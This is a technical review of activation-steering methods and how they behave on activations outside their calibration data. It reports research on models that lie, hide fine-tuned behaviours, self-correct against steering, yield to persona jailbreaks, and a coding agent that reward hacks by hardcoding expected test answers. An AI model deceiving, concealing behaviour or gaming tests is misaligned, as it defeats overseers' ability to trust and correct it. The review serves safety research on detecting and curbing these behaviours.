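The best evidence that a correction can generalise comes from *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026). They fitted an honesty direction for Llama 3.3 70B on only 50 scenarios. In each scenario, the model's instructions described a mistake it had supposedly made, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and a user then asked about it. The model answered once when told to report truthfully and once when told to deflect. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to the average activations of the two sets of answers to get both the direction and a boundary between honest and dishonest answers.

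They then corrected only tokens on the dishonest side of the boundary. The target method moves such a token to a fixed value within the honest range. The mirror method reflects it across the boundary, so tokens that looked more dishonest move further.

| Setting | Measure | Unsteered | Target method | Mirror method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASK, a test that gives the model reasons to lie | honesty score | 53.6% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
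| Among Us, a game in which impostors deceive crewmates | games won by crewmates when the impostors are steered | 49% | 95% | 80% |
| A model that became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on risky financial data | honesty score on MASK | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |

The fourth setting was AuditBench, a set of models fine-tuned to hide a behaviour and not confess to it. An investigating agent found the hidden behaviour in about 80% to 90% of cases when it could apply the honesty correction, compared with about 40% with the benchmark's own honesty-steering tool. The improvements on MASK and Among Us also appeared in a second model, Qwen3.6-27B.

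The fine-tuned model is a particularly hard test because Herbster and colleagues took the direction from the original model. The correction raised the fine-tuned model's honesty above the original model's 56.3%. But it was much less effective against the wider misalignment, reducing the share of misaligned answers from 40.7% to between 20% and 25%.

The same correction also seriously hurt performance on ordinary tasks. Activations from everyday instructions and knowledge questions fell near or below the honesty boundary in Llama, so the target method treated many of them as dishonest. Its answers won only about 9% of comparisons with the unsteered model's answers, where 50% would mean no loss. The mirror method's answers won about 42%, because it barely moves tokens just below the boundary. The mirror method's 80% in Among Us is therefore more convincing than the target method's 95%, since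 impostors who play badly lose more often whether or not they are honest.

The calibration set consisted of honest and dishonest answers about past failures, with no ordinary tasks, so this is a fairly clear case of a correction doing harm on inputs its calibration set did not cover. A range check might have prevented some of the damage by flagging those activations as unfamiliar, but Herbster and colleagues did not test one.

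### Unfamiliar as tasks or as activations

The four settings were new tasks, but their activations may still have fallen within the calibration range. Herbster and colleagues do not report how far these activations lay from those of the 50 scenarios. In most of the settings, the model has information and a reason to hide it, much as in the calibration set. A lie in a game and a lie about a code review could produce similar activations at the layer where the correction acts. If so, the results show that the calibration range extends beyond the topics of the 50 scenarios, not that the correction works outside that range.

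The two settings with fine-tuned models are the most likely exceptions. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so even a familiar prompt produces different activations, though the difference may be small. Without a measurement of that difference, an intervention's success on these models is only suggestive evidence for acting outside the range.

The same gap weakens the evidence on the other side. The long prompts were very unfamiliar inputs, yet a better way of combining token scores recovered nearly all the missed attacks. The jailbreaks looked closer to harmless requests than plain attacks did. Dataset labels are a poor substitute for measuring how far activations are from the calibration range, because a new dataset can produce activations inside the range and familiar requests can produce activations outside it.

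The fitting data probably explain much of the difference between the honesty results and the failures that Hao and colleagues found. Both groups steered a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at a fairly early layer, but Herbster and colleagues fitted their intervention on whole answers that the model had written itself, while Hao and colleagues used answer letters. Steering only some tokens matters less here, because a fixed shift applied to every token also raised honesty on MASK, to 77.1%.

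### Predicting failure in advance

If developers could predict when steering will fail, they might not need to measure distance from the calibration range at all. Some predictors use only the calibration set. Across 36 datasets, Braun found that steering was more reliable when the activation differences from individual pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the wanted and unwanted examples were well separated along the steering vector. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between separation and steering quality across 50 behaviours. The results may disagree because Braun compared the gap between the groups with the spread inside them, while the other paper used the size of the gap.

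Another predictor of steering success is based on the model's output. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) applied a model's final output step to activations from earlier layers and measured how often the correct next word ranked first. Across 24 concepts, the highest rate at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the strength of the steering effect, depending on the model. Steering worked well for continents, where the rate peaked at about 70%, and hardly at all for whether a number is odd or even, where it stayed below 5%.

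Developers can use these predictors to decide which behaviours and layers are worth steering. But the predictors make one prediction for a whole behaviour, so they can't distinguish a familiar activation from an unfamiliar one that receives the same vector.

In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) made predictions for individual prompts. They generated 1.4 million steered answers from three small models, using 150 concepts, 50 ordinary prompts and a range of steering strengths. A language model labelled each answer as under-steered (the concept was missing), successful or over-steered (the answer no longer made sense). Averaged over all strengths, success rates were 11% to 23%, depending on the model and method.

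Their classifier compares activations with and without steering over up to six tokens of a steered answer. They report macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each label and averages the result over the three labels. A perfect score is 1. For difference-of-means vectors, the score was about 0.8 on familiar concepts and 0.7 on unseen ones. The classifier correctly labeled 87% to 93% of over-steered answers. It did worse on successful answers, labeling 20% to 37% of them as under-steered.

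Such a classifier could stop a damaging correction after a few words. But Fan and colleagues fitted a new vector for every concept, including the unseen ones, and used the same 50 prompts for all of them. The "unseen" concepts were therefore new only to the classifier, and the test doesn't show how well the classifier would perform on prompts far from a vector's own calibration set. The classifier's inputs include the size and direction of the change that steering causes, but not the activation's distance from the calibration data. Adding that distance would directly test whether it helps predict failure.

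### Models that correct themselves against steering

A correction can also lose its effect partway through an answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models towards topics unrelated to the question. In one case, they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate a probability while steering it towards body positions. The model began to write about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly relevant explanation, although the steering stayed active throughout.

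Llama 3.3 70B made a successful correction of this kind in 3.8% of steered answers, compared with less than 1% for four smaller models. It made no such restarts in 7,892 unsteered trials. Instructing the model to get back on track if it went off topic raised the rate to 14.8%. McKenzie and colleagues identified 26 internal features that seemed to respond to off-topic text. Switching them off lowered the rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, so they explain only part of the effect.

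McKenzie and colleagues warn that the same tendency to self-correct could interfere with useful safety steering. The risk looks modest so far. They steered the model toward irrelevant topics, at a strength that usually made its first attempt poor, so it had an obvious error to correct. Steering toward honesty may give it less to correct, because an honest answer about a past failure is still relevant to the question. Llama 3.3 70B, which showed this tendency, also became much more honest under steering. Still, the measured rate counts only corrections that the model put into words, and it could be higher in newer models. Developers should therefore score complete answers, because the first few tokens may not show whether the effect of steering lasted.

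### Success plotted against distance

Studies of language models test steering on new datasets and seldom plot success against distance from the calibration data. A robotics paper, *VG-Steer* (2026), comes closer to the plot that developers need. It fits a curve relating a robot's success at its tasks to Mahalanobis distance, once with steering and once without. Success falls to 50% at a distance of 2.8 standard deviations without steering and 3.4 with it. The fitted curves imply these success rates:

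| Distance | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 96% | 92% |
| 3 standard deviations | 31% | 66% |
| 4 standard deviations | 1% | 27% |

Steered success falls steeply with distance, but unsteered success falls faster, so steering helps most on moderately unfamiliar cases. The exact figures are weak evidence because nearly all the information in both fits comes from a middle band of distances, and neither fit has data beyond 4.5 standard deviations. Steering's small disadvantage at 2 standard deviations may not be real. The robot's steering is also a different technique from adding a vector to a language model's activations.

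The pattern nevertheless exposes a gap in the argument for abstaining. A fitted regression's prediction error grows with leverage, which suggests that a correction fitted this way may be least reliable on unfamiliar activations. Even so, it could be better than doing nothing there. Testing this requires comparing steered and unsteered answers at the same distance from the calibration data, with separate scores for the target behaviour and for damage.

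Developers could make this comparison with modest effort for harm that they can provoke in testing. They would sort test prompts into bands by distance and generate answers with and without the correction. If the correction cut the share of harmful answers in a band from 40% to 20%, about 80 answers with it and 80 without it would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting rare harms or small side effects would take far more answers.

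## Rules for abstaining, and what each leaves uncorrected

Several steering methods already leave some activations unchanged, but for different reasons. A method may abstain because its harm check did not flag the activation, because steering showed no benefit in calibration, or because the activation is outside the range of the fitting data. These criteria can conflict. In the numerical example, most harm checks would flag the activation at 10 and trigger a large correction, while a range rule would leave it unchanged.

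### No harm detected

A vector that makes a model refuse harmful requests will, if added to every activation, also make it refuse harmless ones, such as a request to name two countries that use the euro. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) addressed this with conditional activation steering (CAST), which uses a second vector, the condition vector, to determine when to add the first. To build a condition vector for harmful requests, they generated 4,050 harmful prompts, 90 in each of 45 categories, and matched each with a harmless instruction. They averaged the activations over each prompt's tokens and used the direction along which these averages varied most. CAST uses cosine similarity to compare the directions of the current activation and the condition vector. If the similarity falls on the harmful side of a threshold, CAST adds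 the refusal vector at a fixed strength from that point on. Otherwise it adds nothing.

A grid search sets the layer, the threshold and whether CAST steers when the similarity is above or below that threshold. The choice between above and below affects what happens to unfamiliar text. When Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues fitted CAST to toxic language, the search gave "below 0.049" for Qwen 2.5 1.5B and "above 0.024" for Qwen 2.5 7B. An activation at right angles to the condition vector has a similarity of zero, so CAST would steer it in the smaller model and leave it alone in the larger one, though nobody chose either default deliberately.

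CAST's correction has one strength. Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, calculate a strength for each token instead. Their method, Mechanistic Error Reduction with Abstention (MERA), aims to reduce wrong answers on tasks such as spam detection. They define the error as one minus the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, and train a linear probe to predict it from the activation h. MERA then looks for the smallest change v that brings the probe's reading, w·h, down to a threshold c:

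minimise ‖v‖² subject to w·(h + v) ≤ c

If w·h is already at or below c, then v = 0 satisfies the condition and MERA abstains. Otherwise, v has to lower the reading by at least w·h − c. A change of a given length lowers the reading most when it points directly against w, and it then lowers it by ‖w‖ times its length. The shortest sufficient change therefore has length (w·h − c)/‖w‖, which gives

v = −((w·h − c)/‖w‖²) w

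Hedström and colleagues reach the same result, but the shorter formula they print after it has a sign error. It sets v = λw with λ = max(0, (c − w·h)/‖w‖²), which would leave activations above the threshold unchanged and raise those below it to the threshold. Replacing "max" with "min" corrects the formula.

MERA is thus a form of capping that limits a probe's reading. If the reading in the numerical example is the coordinate itself and the threshold is 2, MERA moves 4, 6 and 10 all to 2, shifting them by 2, 4 and 8. The correction grows with the reading, so it is largest where the probe may have the least supporting data. The probe predicts the model's error, which is always between 0 and 1, so a reading of 1.7 must be wrong, yet MERA would correct it more than a plausible 0.9. Hedström and colleagues also used the probes at unfamiliar positions, training them on the token that gives the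 model's answer but applying the correction at every token.

The shortest way to lower a probe's reading may also be a poor way to change behaviour. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared directions ranging from one designed to separate two groups as cleanly as possible to the plain difference of means, holding side effects on neutral text equal. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for detection was, in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. MERA's own results favour the probe's direction instead. Accuracy rose in 24 of 60 tests with the error probe's direction, compared with 15 when Hedström and colleagues substituted a difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker also limit their conclusion to directions calculated by formula, whereas MERA's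 come from trained probes. The best direction for MERA is therefore an open question, but a lower probe reading does not prove that the error is lower.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues replace the on/off switch with a sliding gate. Their method, Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering (DSAS), can be added to any correction T. It changes h to

(1 − g)h + gT(h)

where g is the output of the logistic probe described earlier, which they fitted on 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. A g of 0 leaves the activation unchanged, and a g of 1 applies the full correction.

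The gate's output keeps rising even where there are no data, because its log-odds, log(g/(1 − g)), rise linearly. Suppose that in the numerical example the gate is 0.5 at a value of 2 and 0.9 at 4. The log-odds then rise by 1.1 per unit and reach 8.8 at a value of 10, where g is 0.9998. A different model of the same data gives the opposite result. If both groups follow normal distributions with the means and standard deviations in the example, a value of 10 is over 100 times as likely to come from the target group, because that group is more spread out. Neither result is trustworthy, since both extend a fitted curve into a region with no data.

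Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tested the gate's probabilities on 600 comments that they had not used for fitting. The probabilities differed from the actual frequencies of toxic comments by only 2.5 to 4.9 percentage points on average, depending on the model. But the comments came from the same dataset as the fitting sentences, and the gate's input was an average over each comment's tokens, so the result doesn't extend to single tokens or to unfamiliar text.

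By contrast, when the researchers added heavy noise to the training activations, the gate's outputs moved towards 0.5, and DSAS steered everything at about half strength. An unreliable gate can therefore produce outputs near 0.5 on familiar text and still produce outputs near 0 or 1 on unfamiliar text. If the output is near 0, even a very harmful activation passes almost unchanged.

The table shows the percentage of answers that were still toxic with each of these methods when Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tested them on prompts written to provoke toxic answers. Each method used the setting that reduced toxicity most without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering the MMLU score by more than 3%.

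| Model | Unsteered | CAST | MERA | Difference of means on every token | Difference of means with DSAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 25.5 | 11.5 | 13.2 | 13.7 | 8.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18.5 | 14.1 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.4 | 11.1 | 15.3 | 14.2 | 9.8 |

CAST left most of the toxicity in Gemma in place because its switch rarely turned on, and increasing the steering strength doesn't change answers that it never steers. Gemma's MMLU score hardly changed, from 53.08 to 53.07, as expected from a method that seldom acts. With DSAS, abstaining on harmless tokens reduced toxicity further than steering every token did. Abstaining did less damage to harmless text, so DSAS could steer other tokens more strongly within the same damage limit. This comparison comes from DSAS's own paper, so an independent test would be useful, particularly of the settings chosen for the rival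 methods.

A gate can also remove too much of an intervention's benefit. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards saying "I don't know", but only on questions that a probe had flagged. This protected correct answers. But to pass their test, the gated version also had to keep at least 80% of the "I don't know" answers that ungated steering added on questions where the model was wrong and unsure. Only one of the three models passed.

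### No benefit shown in calibration

MERA can also abstain from steering a task altogether. After training the probes, Hedström and colleagues try ten thresholds on a separate set of labelled questions and measure how much each one changes the model's accuracy. A threshold qualifies only if the gain exceeds

√(log(2K/δ)/(2N))

where K is the number of thresholds tried, N is the number of questions and δ is the accepted probability of error. If several qualify, MERA uses the one with the largest gain. If none does, it leaves every activation alone.

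The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of N independent scores is likely to stray from its true value. Trying more thresholds makes it more likely that one will look good by chance, so the margin grows with K. With K = 10, δ = 0.01 and N = 250, the margin is √(log(2,000)/500) ≈ 0.123, so steering must raise accuracy by more than 12.3 percentage points. A model that already answers 88% of the questions correctly can't qualify, even if steering would fix every mistake.

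Strictly, the margin should be twice as large, or about 25 points. The derivation assumes that each score lies between 0 and 1, but the change on a single question can be −1 (steering spoiled a correct answer), 0 or 1, and Hoeffding's inequality doubles the margin for scores with that wider range. Hedström and colleagues suggest a less cautious method, choosing the threshold on one part of the data and verifying it on the rest. This doesn't help with only 250 questions, because halving the data raises the margin more than testing a single threshold lowers it. Under the original formula, testing one threshold on 125 questions requires a gain of 14.6 points.

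The paper's main results cover six models, five datasets and two ways of reading the model's answer. MERA left accuracy unchanged in 34 of the 60 tests, improved it in 24 and lowered it very slightly in two. An unchanged score can mean either that MERA abstained or that steering made no difference. Steering with a logistic probe and no calibration reduced accuracy to zero in several tests, and adding MERA's calibration prevented the collapse in every case.

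This kind of abstention is badly suited to rare harms. If 1% of calibration answers are harmful, removing all of them lowers the harm rate by only one percentage point, and the margin stays above one point until there are about 38,000 examples. With a few hundred examples, the rule would always abstain, however well the correction worked, and would leave the whole behaviour uncorrected, not just the doubtful cases.

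The guarantee also applies only on average and only to new questions from the same distribution as the calibration questions. A gain of 13 points could mean that steering fixed 20 of every 100 answers and spoiled 7. If users start asking a different kind of question, the guarantee no longer holds, but the rule does not turn the steering off.

DSAS can apply a similar rule to single layers. In some experiments, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues did not steer layers where the gate's cross-validation accuracy was below 75%. They also tried multiplying the steering strength by 2A − 1, where A is that accuracy, so that a layer at 75% received half strength and one at chance received none. This produced a similar trade-off between effect and damage without a cut-off to tune. The scaling removes the half-strength steering that a gate no better than chance would otherwise cause, but it depends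 on familiar data, as MERA's test does.

### Outside the fitted range

Linear-AcT, the 2024 method of Rodríguez and colleagues at Apple, does have a rule based on the range of the fitting data. It treats each coordinate of the activation separately. For one coordinate, it sorts the source values and the target values, pairs the lowest with the lowest and so on up to the highest, and fits a straight line to the pairs by least squares:

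T(a) = ωa + β, with ω = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / Σ(aᵢ − ā)² and β = b̄ − ωā

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the sorted source and target values, and ā and b̄ are their means. Pairing by rank makes sense because the toxic and non-toxic sentences have no natural partners. It matches high source values with high target values and low with low, which turns one set of numbers into the other with the least total movement. The paper's printed slope formula has the target deviations, Σ(bᵢ − b̄)², in the denominator. This appears to be a misprint, since that slope doesn't minimise the squared error the paper specifies.

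In the numerical example, the target values are twice as spread out as the source values, so the slope is 2 and β is 0 − 2 × 4 = −8. The map is T(a) = 2a − 8. It sends the source mean, 4, to the target mean, 0, and 5, one standard deviation above the source mean, to 2, one standard deviation above the target mean. With the misprinted denominator, the slope would be 0.5, and the corrected values would have a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 2.

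Rodríguez and colleagues apply the map only between the lowest and highest source values, a range they call the "transport support". They warn that samples are scarce in the tails and that moving unusual activations may have unexpected effects.

In the example, a slope of 2 doubles a value's distance from the mean, so without limits the map would push every value that starts above 8 further in the harmful direction, sending 10 to 12, for instance. This can happen whenever the source group is narrower than the target group, and Rodríguez and colleagues say that the limits matter most in that case. By default, they use the limited range to suppress a concept and an unlimited one to induce a concept. When the goal is to make a model write about football, for example, the source is text on many subjects and the target is text on one, so the slope is probably below 1 and the map pulls extreme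 values inwards.

| Value | Fixed shift of −4 | Map without limits | Map limited to 1–7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −3.01 | −6.02 | 0.99 |
| 1.01 | −2.99 | −5.98 | −5.98 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6.99 | 2.99 | 5.98 | 5.98 |
| 7.01 | 3.01 | 6.02 | 7.01 |
| 10 | 6 | 12 | 10 |

With the limits, the activation at 10 stays at 10. This is better than 12, but it leaves the most extreme value in the table uncorrected.

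### Jumps at the edge of the range

The limited map moves 6.99 to 5.98 and leaves 7.01 unchanged, so a difference of 0.02 becomes 1.03. A small change in wording could therefore switch the correction on or off. The edge's position is also partly accidental, because it depends on the single highest source example. If the calibration set had included one more toxic sentence, with a value of 7.5, the map would have moved 7.01 to about 6.02.

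At the lower edge, the jump is almost seven units. The value 0.99 is unchanged, while 1.01 moves to −5.98, three standard deviations below the target mean. Both values were ordinary for wanted text. The map treats 1.01 as an unusually low source value, so it produces an unusually low target value. The range rule allows this because 1.01 is within the range. A harm check could prevent it by detecting that the activation needs no correction, so a range rule cannot replace a harm check.

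The rule applies to each coordinate separately, so it can also correct part of an activation and leave the rest. This can be worse than correcting all of it or none of it. Suppose two coordinates both follow the numerical example and have a correlation of 0.95 in the target examples. If an activation has the values 1.1 and 0.9, only the first is within the range, so the rule corrects only the first.

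| Treatment | Result | Squared Mahalanobis distance from the target examples |
|---|---|---|
| leave both | (1.1, 0.9) | 0.4 |
| correct both | (−5.8, −6.2) | 9.6 |
| correct only the first | (−5.8, 0.9) | 114 |

Each value in the last row is within or close to the normal spread of the target examples, but the two coordinates, which normally move together, are now far apart. In a real model, the effect of one such pair among thousands of coordinates may be negligible. Abstaining on the whole activation whenever any coordinate is out of range would avoid the problem, but the method would then abstain nearly all the time, because at least one coordinate would usually be out of range by chance.

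Partial corrections could also compound across layers. Rodríguez and colleagues fit the layers in order, calculating each layer's source values after applying the maps for the earlier layers. Every source example is within the limits by construction, so the later maps are fitted only on activations that the earlier ones have fully corrected. If the rule leaves some coordinates alone in an early layer, the next layer's map receives a kind of activation it wasn't fitted on. More coordinates may then be out of range and go uncorrected.

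### Evidence for the limited range

Rodríguez and colleagues tested nine settings for the limits while reducing toxicity in Gemma 2 2B. Eight covered ranges from the middle fifth of the source values up to all of them, and the ninth had no limits. Among the settings that raised perplexity by less than one point, the full range of source values reduced toxicity the most. Removing the limits raised perplexity further.

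This supports the limited range as a practical default, at least for one model and one behaviour. It is weaker evidence for the reason Rodríguez and colleagues had in mind, which is to avoid bad corrections to extreme toxic activations. In the numerical example, 69% of target values are outside the source range, so the limits mostly protect ordinary text from a correction it doesn't need. Real source and target groups usually overlap much more, but the same effect could explain some or all of the lower perplexity. The test doesn't separate these two benefits. A researcher could do so by removing the limits only for text that a harm check had flagged, then scoring the toxicity and quality of the answers.

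The limits also come from averages over each sentence's tokens, while the map applies to single tokens, which vary more. The rule therefore probably abstains more often than the limits suggest, and many of the tokens it skips may be ordinary.

LinEAS, a later method from the same group, has no such limits and applies its maps to every value, however extreme. *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of straight-line map but trains the maps for all layers together. On Gemma 2 2B, LinEAS reduced toxic answers to 4.0%, compared with 7.8% for Linear-AcT, while perplexity rose from 14.8 to 15.5. On DeepSeek 7B, it did slightly worse than Linear-AcT on toxicity. Since the training method changed too, these results don't show whether the limits were unnecessary.

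There may have been a practical reason to drop the limits. A developer can merge an unlimited straight-line map of fixed strength into a neighbouring layer of the model, so that it adds no computation when the model runs. A map that switches off at two limits is no longer a straight line, so it can't be merged this way.

LinEAS can abstain on individual coordinates. An optional penalty during training leaves a coordinate unchanged for all inputs unless changing it helps enough on the fitting data. In Qwen 7B, changing only about 1% of the coordinates reduced toxicity about as much as changing all of them, and both perplexity and the MMLU score improved. The paper calls the number of changed coordinates the "support", which is not the same as the transport support in Linear-AcT. The penalty limits how much of an activation a bad correction can affect, but an activation far outside the fitted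 range still receives the full map in the coordinates that are changed.

### Leaving an activation alone is also a choice

Rodríguez and colleagues call their rule "on the conservative side", but it is conservative about making corrections, not necessarily about preventing harm. When a method abstains, it leaves in place whatever risk the unmodified model poses on that activation, and developers usually build an intervention because they have found that model's behaviour unacceptable on some inputs. In Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues' tests, the unmodified models gave toxic answers to between 19% and 29% of the prompts. The risk is probably higher than usual for an activation that a harm check has flagged.

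There are good reasons, though, to leave the model unmodified when an activation is unfamiliar and no harm check has flagged it. The model's training covered vastly more text than the few hundred examples behind a typical correction, and its developers have probably tested it on a wider range of inputs. A correction can also weaken the model's learned refusals, as happened with jailbreaks in Goyal and Daumé's experiments. These reasons count for less once a check has flagged the activation, because the flag is some direct evidence against the model's default behaviour, although the check may itself be unreliable so far from its data. Transport support treats flagged and unflagged activations the same way because it doesn't account for harm.

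People who want harmful output can search for any region where a safeguard switches itself off. Even when nobody does, average results can hide the harm from abstaining. If 1% of toxic answers came from activations that a range rule had left alone, correcting all of them would lower an overall toxicity rate of 4% by only 0.04 percentage points. Developers could measure the harm directly by recording each case in which a harm check raised a flag and the range rule blocked the correction, then scoring the text that followed.

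## Ways of acting outside the range

Transport support leaves the activation at 10 unchanged. A developer who prefers to correct it must decide how far to move it, and the available rules move it to values as far apart as 12 and −3.9. The results differ mostly because the rules place different requirements on the activation.

### Starting inside a range and ending inside one

An activation should resemble the source examples before a correction and the target examples after it. A rule can meet either requirement without the other.

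In the numerical example, the source examples run from 1 to 7, and 95% of the target values lie between about −3.9 and 3.9. The fitted map, T(a) = 2a − 8, sends an activation at 4, inside the source range, to 0, inside the target range. It sends 1.01, also inside the source range, to −5.98, outside the target range. An activation at 10 starts outside the source range. The map sends it to 12, outside the target range, but a rule that sent it to 3 would put it inside.

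A correction can still do damage when it moves an activation from outside the calibration range to inside it. If the 10 came from an unfamiliar language, moving it to 3 makes this coordinate look like ordinary English text and may erase something the later layers depend on. Before committing to a correction, a system can check that the activation both starts and ends inside the range. Each check takes only some arithmetic on the activation, but neither one tests the text that follows.

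### Extrapolating the fitted map

The simplest way to act is to ignore the limits and apply the map everywhere. For T(a) = ωa + β, the distance that the map moves a value is

T(a) − a = (ω − 1)(a − a\*), where a\* = β/(1 − ω)

The value a\* is a fixed point, meaning the map leaves it unchanged. With ω = 2 and β = −8, a\* is 8. The map pushes values above 8 in the wrong direction, and the push grows with distance from 8, so 10 becomes 12 and 20 becomes 32.

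The fixed point lies (ā − b̄)/(ω − 1) above the source mean, where ā and b̄ are the source and target means. If the target examples were 1.5 times as spread out as the source examples, the fixed point would be at 12, and the map would still lower a 10 slightly. If they were three times as spread out, the fixed point would be at 6, inside the source range, and the map would raise a 7 to 9. Limiting the map to the source range therefore prevents corrections in the wrong direction only when the fixed point lies outside that range.

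When ω is below 1, extrapolation moves activations towards the map's fixed point. With a target standard deviation of 0.5, the map is T(a) = 0.5a − 2 and its fixed point is −4. Every value, however extreme, moves halfway towards −4, so 10 becomes 3.

An activation at 10 is six standard deviations above the source mean, so the map sends it to six target standard deviations above the target mean. That is 12 when the target standard deviation is 2, and 3 when it is 0.5. Both results are equally unusual relative to their target examples, even though 3 looks much safer than 12. A map fitted by matching ranks preserves how unusual a value is, so extending it beyond the calibration range can't make an unusual activation ordinary.

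### Simpler corrections beyond the edge

A developer can instead use the fitted map up to 7 and a simpler rule above it. The map sends 6.99 to 5.98. The table compares the options, including abstention.

| Rule above 7 | 7.01 becomes | 10 becomes | 20 becomes | Result for 10, in target standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 7.01 | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Extend the map | 6.02 | 12 | 32 | 6 |
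| Shift by the difference in means (−4) | 3.01 | 6 | 16 | 3 |
| Clamp the input to 7, then apply the map | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Keep the correction found at 7 (−1) | 6.01 | 9 | 19 | 4.5 |
| Cap at the target's 95th percentile | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 1.6 |

Clamping the input treats every value above 7 as if it were 7. At 10, this happens to give the same result as the mean shift, but at 20 the two results are far apart. Keeping the edge correction moves the activation by only one unit. Both rules match the fitted map at 7, so a small change in wording can't switch a large correction on or off. The mean shift and the cap jump at 7 if they take over from the map there, but a developer can avoid this by using either one for all values.

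The best rule depends on what the score of 10 represents. If it is an intense form of the familiar behaviour, the cap is the most promising because it removes all of the excess. If it is something harmless that happens to score high, the cap does the most damage among the rules that lower the score, moving it by 6.7 units, and the edge correction does the least. A harm check might distinguish the two cases if it were reliable that far outside the calibration range.

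Only the cap brings 10 inside the target range. It also needs just a direction and a limit, with no fitted relationship between starting and ending values. But it assumes that the direction still means the same thing at 10 as at 4.

### Activation capping on the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues tested capping on the Assistant Axis, to keep models from drifting into other personas. Their rule is

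h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where v is a unit vector along the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the activation's projection onto it and τ is the threshold. If the projection is above τ, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If it is below, the rule raises it to exactly τ. High values are the good ones on this axis, so the cap is really a floor.

They set τ to a percentile of the projections of 912,000 calibration responses, trying the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th. Capping one layer had little useful effect, so they capped several neighbouring layers at once. Capping worked best at the 25th percentile in both models, on layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

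On 1,100 combinations of a persona-based jailbreak and a harmful question, these settings cut harmful responses by nearly 60%. Scores on four benchmarks (instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence) did not fall overall, and some rose slightly. Lu and colleagues seem to have chosen the layers and the percentile using these same scores, so both results may somewhat overstate how well the cap works. They then replayed several worrying conversations with the cap on. In one, a jailbreak told Qwen to act as a broker of insider information. The capped model still played the role, but it refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives.

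How often a cap acts depends on which end the percentiles are counted from. If Lu and colleagues counted from the role-playing end, as is normal, a 1st-percentile cap changes 1% of the calibration responses and a 25th-percentile cap changes 25%. The better results at the 25th percentile would then favour frequent correction over correcting only extremes. But they also place the average assistant response near the 25th percentile, which would be odd under that count because the dataset is mostly role-play, and they call the 1st percentile the "stricter" setting. Both remarks make sense if they counted from the assistant end, in which case the 25th-percentile cap changes 75% of the calibration responses and the 1st-percentile cap changes nearly all of them.

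Either way, the successful cap mostly corrected activations well inside its calibration range. This is good evidence that moving a familiar kind of activation back to a normal value can reduce harm with little downside, but a clean test of acting only outside the range would need a cap that changed only activations beyond those in the calibration responses.

### Directions transfer better than thresholds

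Other languages come closer to such a test, because their default states all fall below the English threshold. Yoo and colleagues point out that the cap would move activations furthest in the languages with the least text on the web. The direction of the Assistant Axis also varies by language, and its cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Pushing a Swahili activation one unit along the English axis moves it 0.38 units along the Swahili axis and 0.93 units perpendicular to it.

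Although the English threshold doesn't transfer to other languages, steering with the English direction reduced harm in them about as well as steering with each language's own direction. Yoo and colleagues translated a role-play jailbreak and 315 unsafe requests into nine languages, then added a fixed vector pointing towards the assistant end. At the highest strength, the share of responses that gave useful help with the harmful request fell from 51.1% to 22.9%. Each language's own axis did slightly better than the English one at every strength, but the gap was statistically clear only at the lowest strength, where it was 1.8 percentage points. Yoo and colleagues did not measure how capping at the English threshold affects harmless answers in those languages.

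The same pattern appears in a very different setting. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, tried to stop a coding agent from reward hacking, which here means passing a faulty test by trickery, such as hardcoding the expected answers. They fitted a difference-of-means direction on 24 Qwen3.5-27B transcripts. They compared caps with constant shifts on 30 tasks, running each task twice with corrupted tests and twice with the original tests.

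| Intervention | Hacked the corrupted tests | Submitted an honest attempt | Solved the original tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Cap at 0 | 10% | 67% | 75% |
| Cap at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Cap at −16 | 0% | 85% | 73% |
| Constant shift of −2 | 3% | 80% | 72% |
| Constant shift of −6 | 0% | 78% | 77% |

With 60 runs per cell, the differences between caps and shifts could easily be due to chance. The best results came from adding a vector that Meek and colleagues had trained directly to make honest statements more likely. It eliminated hacking, with a solve rate of 82%.

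Meek and colleagues give three reasons to prefer caps anyway. A cap makes smaller changes on average, leaves many tokens alone, and limits how far the activation can go in one direction, so a developer has less of activation space to understand. To compare sizes fairly, they measure each change δ by its Mahalanobis length, √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), where Σ is the covariance of unsteered activations. All three reasons are sensible, but the solve rates don't yet show a benefit from the smaller changes.

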